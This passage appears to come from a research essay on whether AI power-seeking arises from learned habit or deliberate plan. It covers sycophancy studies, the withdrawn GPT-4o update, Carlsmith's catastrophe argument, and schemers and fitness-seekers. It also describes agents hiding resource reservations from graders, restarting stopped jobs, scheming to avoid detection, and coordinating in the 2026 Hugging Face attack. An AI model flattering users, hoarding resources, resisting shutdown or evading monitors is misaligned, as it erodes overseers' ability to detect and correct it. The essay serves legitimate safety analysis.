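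AI Impacts' summary of its conversation with Victoria Krakovna, *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, lists her reasons for doubt. She finds it hard to tell a system that pursues a goal from one whose learned heuristics lead towards that goal in some situations, and to tell power-seeking from rational action. She also thought that the systems of 2023 were not goal-directed enough to seek power. That last reason is weaker now, because at least some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were following a plan, though a model that can plan an attack may still flatter its users out of habit.

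Hadshar thinks sycophantic models are probably just imitating their training text, which presumably contains many people agreeing with one another. In early experiments that Hadshar cites, larger models gave more sycophantic answers, and so did models with more training on human feedback. The first result fits imitation, since larger models imitate text better, and the second fits reinforcement, so both may contribute to sycophancy.

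### From approval to agreement

Developers often train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Typically, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. Suppose a user defends a mistaken claim, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the mistake in 55 comparisons out of 100. If the preferred answer earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, agreeing earns 0.55 on average and correcting earns 0.45. Training then makes agreement more and more likely, so a slight preference among raters can produce a model that nearly always agrees, unless another part of the reward, such as a bonus of more than 0.1 for accuracy, favours correcting the user. The model then gains influence if users who liked its answers trust it more and return to it.

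Turner's argument about sycophancy closely follows his argument about power. People train AI systems to produce answers that people approve of. Because many tasks consist of writing text for someone to judge, a model will easily stumble on flattering answers that win approval. Reward then strengthens flattery until the model tends to echo users' beliefs as well as answer their questions. In the argument about power, gaining power helps a model finish tasks, so rewarding finished tasks strengthens the tendency to gain power. Sycophancy is a useful precedent for Turner because it is widespread in real models, although nobody set out to train it.

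The argument about sycophancy predicts only that the model will flatter people, whereas the parallel argument about power ends by predicting that the AI will want power for its own sake. Models that flatter people confirm the first prediction, but they do not show that reinforced behaviour turns into a motive.

The order of events also differs. An agent gets a spare machine before it is rewarded for finishing a job, so the reward can strengthen whatever led it to get the machine. A user's trust mostly grows after the user has rated an answer, often in later conversations that the training program never scores. Reward therefore strengthens agreement with users directly, and influence is a by-product. The two cases would be more alike if developers rewarded models when users came back. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests new versions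 on a small group of users and looks at their usage patterns as well as their ratings. A company that releases whichever version people use most is selecting for a kind of influence, even if no single training run rewards it.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

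OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

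OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and it says this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can contribute to sycophancy, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Comparing the release with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have shown how much they mattered.

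Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with Claude that could distort their beliefs or values, or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. The researchers then wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke answers of this kind, and had a preference model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. Anthropic had trained that model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and using it to choose did not much change how common the problematic answers were. Rewarding raw user approval thus seems to favour such answers, while a more carefully designed reward may be roughly neutral.

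Sycophancy remains common in newer models. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies the same descriptions of decisions, each with a note about which way the user was leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. The researchers found no significant trend since 2024.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Without special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark and was 59.6% accurate on another, in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers. Instructions to put accuracy first raised accuracy on the second benchmark to 81.9%, while instructions to put agreement first lowered it to 8.7%. If this is a habit, a paragraph of text can weaken or strengthen it considerably, which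 is not true of the simple agent's habit of reserving spare machines.

### Trust, return and changed judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, that tested whether agreeable answers give a model influence. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight turns, people whose model endorsed their actions rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those whose model disapproved, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

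In this experiment and another with imagined conflicts, agreement raised participants' trust in the model by 6% to 9% and their willingness to use it again by 13%. In the third experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the advice less if they thought it came from an AI, but the researchers found no difference in how much the advice affected their judgement.

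Cheng and colleagues had no neutral model for comparison, because participants often took neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral model in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In the longest of their five studies, they assigned 1,364 people to talk to an agreeable, neutral or challenging model every other day for three weeks, or to no model.

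People generally preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) among users of the agreeable model than among users of the neutral one. Users of the agreeable model were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three models without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say it understood them best. These effects on dependence are modest, but they appeared even though the models had no memory of earlier conversations.

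People can apparently trust a sycophantic model less and still be swayed by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic model about a conflict. Some of them saw a banner warning that the model might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their moral trust in the model by 0.18 standard deviations and their willingness to return to it by 0.15. It had no reliable effect on how right they felt or on whether they wanted to repair the relationship, though the experiment can't rule out a small benefit.

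The strongest counter-evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who gave 1,510 people decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger or invest in a fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then either chatted with a model or decided without one. The gap between people leaning in opposite directions was about 1.03 standard deviations without a chat and about 0.81 after a chat with the ordinary model, even though that model was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom predicted that the model would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

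The model gave people facts and opposing arguments along with the flattery, and they seem to have adjusted for the flattery they expected. A version told to be more sycophantic left the gap almost as wide as it was without any chat, so its users decided much as they would have alone.

These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings because the studies made different comparisons. A model that endorses someone's behaviour leaves them surer of themselves than one that condemns it, but ordinary AI advice may still make people less one-sided than no advice. The subject may matter too, since people are probably more defensive about a quarrel with a friend than about an investment. In Naveed and Fain's study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. The participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and satisfying than the others, but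 they changed their opinions about as often whichever version they used.

Outside the laboratory, strong effects seem rare. Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality in 0.076% of them, most often because Claude validated what the user already believed. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. A few users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. The true figures may be higher, because the records don't include people who never returned to report what happened.

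### Who holds the influence

A model can affect many people without having power over them. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a proposed law with a sycophantic model. Half favour the law and half oppose it, and the model moves each person half a point further in the direction they already leaned. Everyone's opinion changes, but the average stays the same. A model that moved each person only a tenth of a point towards the law would affect individuals less but be far more useful to someone who wanted the law passed. Power helps its holder reach many different objectives, so the holder must be able to choose the direction in which opinions move.

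The trust a model builds by agreeing with users could be power of this kind if someone later used it to promote a product or a candidate. But a model that can only agree cannot use trust this way, because it would have to stop agreeing as soon as it recommended something unwelcome.

A model can harm a user without gaining power. Someone who sends a message the model drafted and regrets it has lost something, but the model can do no more than before. Conversely, Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to an adviser need not disempower anyone. But a person who follows a model's advice on everything gives it a great deal of influence, even if the advice is always good.

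The company that runs the model is much better placed to use this influence. It can change the model's behaviour for all users at once, as OpenAI did when it changed the system prompt in April 2025. It may also earn money from returning users, and Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. However, there may be a limit to how much sycophancy users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

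Continued operation is also a form of power, so a model could benefit from its users' loyalty if that loyalty made a company reluctant to withdraw it. However, OpenAI began to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days, even though the people who tried it seemed to like it.

### Sycophancy under the three views

Under Carlsmith's definition, a model with flawed objectives would be seeking power if it agreed with users because it predicted that their trust would serve those objectives. Current models know enough about people to make that prediction, but reward for approval can explain their agreement without it. None of these experiments tested whether the models were planning in this way.

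Sycophancy fits the behavioural view better, since agreeable answers tend to make users trust the model more and want to return, whatever goes on inside it. Under Turner and colleagues' measure, even trust that the model never uses would count as power, just as the habitual agent's idle spare machine does. But a model with a fixed habit of agreeing cannot put that trust to other uses, so it may be misleading to describe its effect on users as power.

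People who expect habits to become drives could see sycophancy as an early stage of that change. A model that earned approval in many kinds of conversation might develop a drive for approval, and then look for new ways to get it. But training rewarded approval, and a model could have a drive for it without any drive to gain users' trust or bring them back.

Researchers could test whether a model has a goal of gaining influence by letting it discover from a user's records that the user returns only to advisers who criticise them. A model that agrees out of habit would keep agreeing, while one with a goal of keeping the user would start to criticise. The records must not read like a request for criticism, because Naveed and Fain's results suggest that even a habitually agreeable model would follow such a request.

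## Whether power gained by habit is as dangerous as power gained by plan

An agent that takes a machine from a hospital does the same damage that day whether it acts from habit or by plan. Any difference in danger depends on how easily people can stop the behaviour afterwards and what it turns into if they don't.

### Stopping a habit

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI system gaining power in unintended ways and prevent it. In an easy case, a laboratory sees a system try to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. A system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to get rid of.

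An AI system's copies of itself would be hard to remove even if it made them purely out of habit. Suppose training rewarded an agent for backing up its work, and it now copies everything it can access, including its own weights, to every server it can reach. It doesn't hide or defend the copies, but people still have to find them all, and any copy that somebody runs will start making backups again. The damage is passive, like the nuclear contamination in Carlsmith's example, but cleaning it up could take years.

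Some habits look like resistance. An agent that runs long jobs may learn to restart any process that stops, because a stopped process earns no reward. If an operator stops one of its jobs to free a machine, the agent starts the job again. The operator can then withdraw the agent's permission to start jobs, and an agent acting only from habit has no learned way around that. Because such an agent resists only in ways that training happened to reward, its resistance is easier to overcome than planned resistance, though perhaps not in an emergency, when the operator has no time to find out why the job keeps restarting.

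### Training against what people can see

Retraining can remove a habit, but it can penalise only behaviour that somebody notices. Carlsmith warns that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. He calls such remedies band-aids because they change what people observe without changing the system's objectives.

The same thing can happen with an agent that has no objectives, such as the one that learned to reserve spares only at weekends. Suppose reserving a spare openly earns this agent 0.9, reserving one through a second account earns 0.88 because it takes a little longer, and going without earns 0.7. Graders then start deducting 1 for every spare they see, but they see only the open ones. Open reservations now earn −0.1, so the second account becomes the best option.

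If a habitual agent never uses a second account during training, it learns to go without the reservation, and the penalty has worked. If it occasionally uses one, reward strengthens the hidden reservation. A planner can choose the second account without having tried it before, because it can predict that the graders won't see it. Penalties therefore remove habits more reliably than plans. But developers often want an agent to try many things in training, and the more it tries, the more likely it is to happen upon a version of the habit that the graders miss.

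Carlsmith hopes that weak systems will provide "warning shots", early attempts to gain power that people notice and contain. He expects fewer of them as systems improve, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people would catch. This reasoning applies to planners, but a habitual agent keeps reserving spares in front of the graders unless training has taught it to recognize when they are looking. The number of visible incidents is therefore a fair guide to how common a habit is, but not to how common plans are. If incidents fall after a change in training, the developers may have removed a habit, or they may have taught a planner to avoid detection.

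### A planner that doesn't think of power

Habits could also make planners safer. Carlsmith says it would be great news if his "delicate dance", in which a planner keeps overlooking ways to gain power, proved easy to train. Training will presumably select strongly against observable power-seeking and might also discourage thoughts about power.

Carlsmith discusses a comparison with humans, which he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most people hardly ever consider murder to solve a problem, perhaps because their upbringing reinforced a rule against it. Carlsmith replies that murder seldom serves people's aims anyway, since they object to it themselves and others would punish them. He expects people to think of it much more often if it would regularly serve their aims, as it might for a sociopath in a lawless society. By the same reasoning, a planner might ignore power only as long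 as power is of little use to it.

The reply is convincing if the planner skips such plans to save effort, because it would then have a reason to reconsider them when power became more useful. A pure habit would not respond to that change, just as the spare-machine agent does not respond when spares become useless. Although this insensitivity to change wastes machines in a reliable data centre, it is desirable in a habit of restraint.

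Such a habit is more likely to fail because it covers too few cases. Suppose training penalised the planner for opening second accounts and for stealing passwords. It may still consider asking another agent to hold machines on its behalf, because that plan resembles nothing it was penalised for. A more inventive search will find more plans of this kind. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks it plausible that selecting very strongly against observable power-seeking would help a lot, as long as people keep realistic control over what the system can do and the situations it meets.

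### From habits to plans

The fact that today's AI systems act from habit would offer little reassurance if later systems came to plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that any system able to outdo people at virtually all intellectual work will plan, because planning solves problems more flexibly than heuristics that each fit one context. A system that plans should recognise how useful power is, and the usual argument from instrumental convergence would then apply to it.

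To gain power by plan, a system needs both the ability to plan and goals that more power would serve. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. A goal like "maximise pleasure" has no limit in time or space, so more resources always help, whereas a moderate amount of money is enough for "have fun tonight". They add that a system able to do many things at once may seek power even when something else would serve its goal better, just as people look after their health in other ways even though water may be what they need most to stay alive.

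A system might get from particular habits to a plan for power by studying itself, though this step is less clear. Suppose the spare-machine agent can read its own logs and keep notes. It finds that it has reserved a spare for every job, infers that this helped because spares protect jobs from failure, and writes that down. It can then use this fact in planning, and may look for other kinds of protection that training never rewarded, such as backup copies or administrator rights.

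But the same note could end the habit, because an agent that knows what spares are for has a reason to stop reserving them where machines never fail. The danger is greater if the agent misreads its own history and writes down that it likes to have machines, because it may then treat a habit as a goal. Habits might also direct the agent's planning, rather than the reverse, by determining when it plans and what it plans for, as hunger leads a person to plan dinner. The agent would then have many small projects and no overall ambition.

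### Inconsistent errors on long tasks

A plan to gain power over months would require a system to stick to one aim through thousands of steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

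error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose a job needs two machines. One agent always reserves four, and another reserves either none or four with equal probability. Both are off by two every time, so their average squared error is 4. The first agent's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second agent reserves two on average, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

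Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to keep running.

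Model size made less difference. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate each step of an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

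Critics objected to drawing conclusions about future systems from these measurements. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, even though it would almost never be wrong. The same post finds that the evidence on model size is mixed but leans against the paper. In Google's Gemma 3 models, errors became more consistent with size in four of five groups of questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion. A reply on behalf of the paper's team conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications and that the word "coherence" had misled readers.

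Error-incoherence also cannot distinguish a fixed routine from a fixed plan. The agent that always reserves four machines has an error-incoherence of 0 in either case. The results are therefore some evidence against long, steady plans in the models of 2025, but no evidence against rigid habits.

Inconsistency may not protect people for long, either. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one OpenAI model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. They note that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, which usually can't be undone. But a system could still compare 32 draft plans before acting. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued information about their scoring for days and could check one another's work.

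Hägele and colleagues also explain why a rewarded habit might outlast other errors. They split bias into the gap between the model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. As models become more capable, variance and the first gap may shrink towards zero. If the reward was badly chosen, the second gap would then account for most of the remaining error. For example, if an agent gets more reward by taking machines its designers wanted left free, better training would make it take them more reliably.

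### Patterns that get themselves selected

Planning and habit both arise through selection, because training keeps whatever produced well-rewarded behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) uses this to predict what will motivate an AI system. It treats the system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect what the system does. A pattern's influence is how much it changes the system's actions, and in how many contexts. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it.

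The next step in the method is to find where a pattern's aim lies in a chain of causes. Finishing jobs leads to reward, reward gives the pattern influence in the deployed system, and that influence leads to later results, such as money or control.

- A schemer aims at something that comes after selection, such as long-term power, and behaves well in training in order to get there.
- A fitness-seeker aims at selection itself or at something just before it, such as reward.
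- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives and routines that together happen to earn a high reward.

A system can gain power either before it earns reward or after it has been selected. Gathering resources during a programming task may lead to reward, so training can strengthen that habit directly, as it does the habit of reserving spare machines. Long-term power, however, could come only after selection. An agent that only collected machines would never finish a job, so a habit of gathering resources can't earn the highest reward alone and has to survive in combination with other habits.

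All three kinds of system may behave identically in training but very differently later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) uses cheating on tests as an example. A capable system that wants reward has a reason to find any new way of getting it. A system that cheats because of several routines fitted to its training is unlikely to competently pursue a strategy very unlike anything in that training. This supports the view that power gained by habit is less dangerous, at least while the system still acts from habit.

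Learned routines may give way to general motives as training continues. When a system meets a new kind of task, none of its old routines fits, but it may still be able to predict which actions would earn a high reward. Training then strengthens whatever general motive led it to choose those actions. Over many new tasks, general motives would grow stronger relative to specialised ones. The argument is weaker if developers use only a handful of reward schemes, since one routine or motive for each might then be enough. Routines also have the advantage of being faster than reasoning. The order of events matters too, because a system penalised for a trick early in training may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have been rewarded.

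*Clarifying the role* concedes that the model's greatest omission is what systems do when they reflect on their own motives, which might be the main influence on those motives. The model also barely covers notes and memories that pass between copies of a system after training.

### What selection against visible misbehaviour may leave behind

Christiano raised a related worry in 2018, which Carlsmith quotes, that "a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking behavior". The goal developers intend is a much narrower target, so a search for systems that perform well might more often find one that behaves well to gain influence than one that has the intended goal. This is again an argument from counting goals, and it is only as strong as the assumption that training picks among them more or less evenly.

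*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an "honest test" in which developers truthfully offer a system control over its own reward in a sealed environment. A system that cares only about reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. An influence-seeker, which aims to remain the system that does the work after deployment, should decline to avoid detection. If developers train away the behaviour that the test reveals, they may remove the reward-seekers and leave the influence-seekers. They may also just teach reward-seekers not to believe the offer.

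Redwood Research thinks that competition would tempt developers to keep training until the warning signs disappeared, so power gained by plan could become hard to correct even if they noticed the problem early. It suspects that rote patterns of behaviour are less dangerous, because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar circumstances. But the boundary between plan and habit is blurred. Redwood Research points out that a fitness-seeker need not work out how to get selected each time. It could store most of that reasoning and then act out of habit much of the time.

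Selection can spread a habit even if no part of the system wants it to spread. Suppose one deployed agent in 100 reserves spare resources out of habit. Fewer of its jobs fail, so every month operators copy agents with the habit 20% more often than agents without it. After 25 months, about half of all agents have the habit. If the operators then limit reservations, the versions that happen to get around the limit will finish more jobs, and operators will copy those. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. An individual agent with the habit can't adapt to a new obstacle, but a population of them can adapt through retraining and copying. The population adapts only as fast as new versions are released, so people have time to respond that they might not have against a planner.

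### A million small excesses

A habit may also matter because many agents share it. Suppose a million agents each need 100 GPU-hours a week (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour), and each reserves 5% more than it needs. Together they hold 5 million unneeded GPU-hours a week, equivalent to about 30,000 processors sitting idle all week.

The shortage could lead agents to hoard more, which would make it worse. If each missing hour leads agents to reserve another half-hour as a precaution, the total is 5 million × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), or 10 million hours. If each missing hour leads them to reserve another 0.8 hours, the total is 25 million. At one hour or more, the hoarding grows until there is nothing left to reserve. Bank runs grow in the same way, and they don't require depositors to have a common plan either.

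A single planner in control of 30,000 processors could run many copies of itself or train a new model, whereas the million agents can't do anything with five idle hours each. They have deprived others of power without any one of them gaining much. The remedy is also simpler, because one update could correct all of them if they run on the same weights.

Scattered resources become more dangerous if someone can gather them. Suppose the agents have also learned to lend idle machines to any agent that asks, because training rewarded cooperation. One planner that sends the right request could then collect most of the 5 million hours and direct how they are used. Something similar happened in the Hugging Face attack, where one agent coordinated hundreds and many others joined with little idea of what the attack would achieve. Someone who counts only the planners in a population of agents could therefore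 badly underestimate what the agents can do.

Carlsmith stresses that people could lose control to many competing systems as well as to one, just as no single human rules the chimpanzees. So it matters less whether a single system is in charge. But the humans in his comparison all use their power for their own purposes, and the million agents do not.

### The argument for catastrophe under two definitions

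These differences affect the best-known argument that AI power-seeking could end in catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. It concerns systems that plan with strategic awareness and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

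| Premise | Estimate in 2021 | If power-seeking requires a goal and a plan | If a reliable tendency is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build such systems | 65% | Needed | Capable systems that don't plan would also do |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Needed | Easier to support |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | Needs flawed objectives | Easier to support, since rewarded habits count |
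| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Needs damage by planners | Easier to support, since damage by habit counts |
| 5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Planners can resist and wait | Harder to support, since many cases lack resistance |
| 6. That would be an existential catastrophe | 95% | Unchanged | Unchanged |

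Multiplied together, the estimates give about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

Premise 3 is much easier to defend under the broad definition. The narrow version requires evidence that developers can't reliably give planners harmless objectives, and Carlsmith was unsure how hard it would be to give them such objectives. The broad version requires only that training often rewards unwanted ways of gaining power and that the resulting systems still appeal to buyers. An agent that reserves spares is a good example, because it finishes more jobs.

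Under premise 4, the broad definition includes damage that nobody planned, which can be very large. Carlsmith cites estimates of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. Hoarding processors would do far less damage. At $2 an hour, 5 million wasted GPU-hours a week cost $520 million a year, and at that rate it would take more than 1,900 years to reach a trillion dollars. An AI's habits would have to give it power over something more vital, such as electricity or payments, to make the premise true.

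Planning matters most for premise 5. Carlsmith sees a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He thinks the harm could grow from the first to the second partly because planners may behave well long after deployment, until circumstances favour them. An agent acting only from habit can't time its behaviour this way. Its habits are also tied to the conditions that formed them, so an agent that has only learned to reserve machines from a working data centre loses its power when the data centre closes.

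Climate change is a reason not to entirely dismiss the danger of power gained by habit. Carlsmith uses it to show that warnings may not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. The resistance to fixing it comes from people who benefit from what causes the harm, not from the atmosphere itself, and people might defend a profitable habit in AI systems just as stubbornly. The damage could then last for decades, but permanent disempowerment would also require people to lose the ability to change their minds.

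Mixing the definitions can inflate the risk estimate. Carlsmith's estimates for premises 3 to 5 multiply to 10.4%. The broad definition includes every case that the narrow one does, so with premises 1 and 2 held fixed it can't give a lower total. Suppose, for illustration, that it raises premises 3 and 4 to 90% each. If habits alone never disempower humanity, the total stays at 10.4%, so premise 5 must fall from 40% to about 13%. Someone who leaves premise 5 at 40% gets a total of 32%, about three times as high, with no new evidence that anything could disempower humanity.

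The argument equivocates by using "power-seeking" in the broad sense to collect evidence for premises 3 and 4, and in the narrow sense to explain why people couldn't stop it. Carlsmith avoids this by requiring planning from the first premise. He acknowledges that systems outside his definition might also seek power in misaligned ways, and would add a percentage point or two to his 5% estimate for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all the premises. Anyone who thinks habits add more risk than that needs a separate argument for how they could lead to a permanent loss of control.

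### Counting incidents and choosing remedies

A single tally of "power-seeking incidents" can lead to the same mistake. If a million agents with the same weights each reserve a spare, they make a million acquisitions because of a single fault. The 5 million hours are the useful figure for judging harm, but one well-documented case of an agent finding a new way round an unfamiliar obstacle is better evidence about premise 5 than all the reservations together.

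A useful record would therefore list what a system gained and whether anyone had authorised it, with a separate entry for evidence of planning. It must allow "unknown" as an entry. The cryptocurrency mining during ROME's development would count as an unauthorised gain with an unknown motive, and the Hugging Face attack as a gain with clear evidence of planning by some of the agents.

The remedies depend on whether the agent gains power by habit or by plan. If it habitually reserves spare resources, developers can make it go without them often enough in training to learn that it does just as well. Operators can also cap reservations or charge more for them. If the agent is planning to gain power, limiting the other accounts and permissions it can reach matters more. When the cause is unknown, it is safer to assume the agent is planning wherever the extra protection adds little burden.

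Satisfying a system's preferences can also work if they are modest. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that an unintended preference that is easy to satisfy is not dangerous in itself, but becomes dangerous when getting around the developers is the best way to satisfy it. An agent that prefers to have one spare machine might cause no trouble once it has one. Providing a spare machine would not change an agent that reserves machines out of habit, because it would still send the reservation command at the start of every job. Nor would one machine be enough for a planner whose goal always benefits from more.

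Training against observed misbehaviour carries the opposite risk, because it suits habits but may remove only the visible part of a planner's misbehaviour. Redwood Research therefore advises developers not to fit their training too closely to their tests for misalignment, and warns that keeping the tests out of training may not be enough. If an agent stops reserving spares after retraining, the developers still need to find out why, for example by giving it a way to get spares that was not covered in training.
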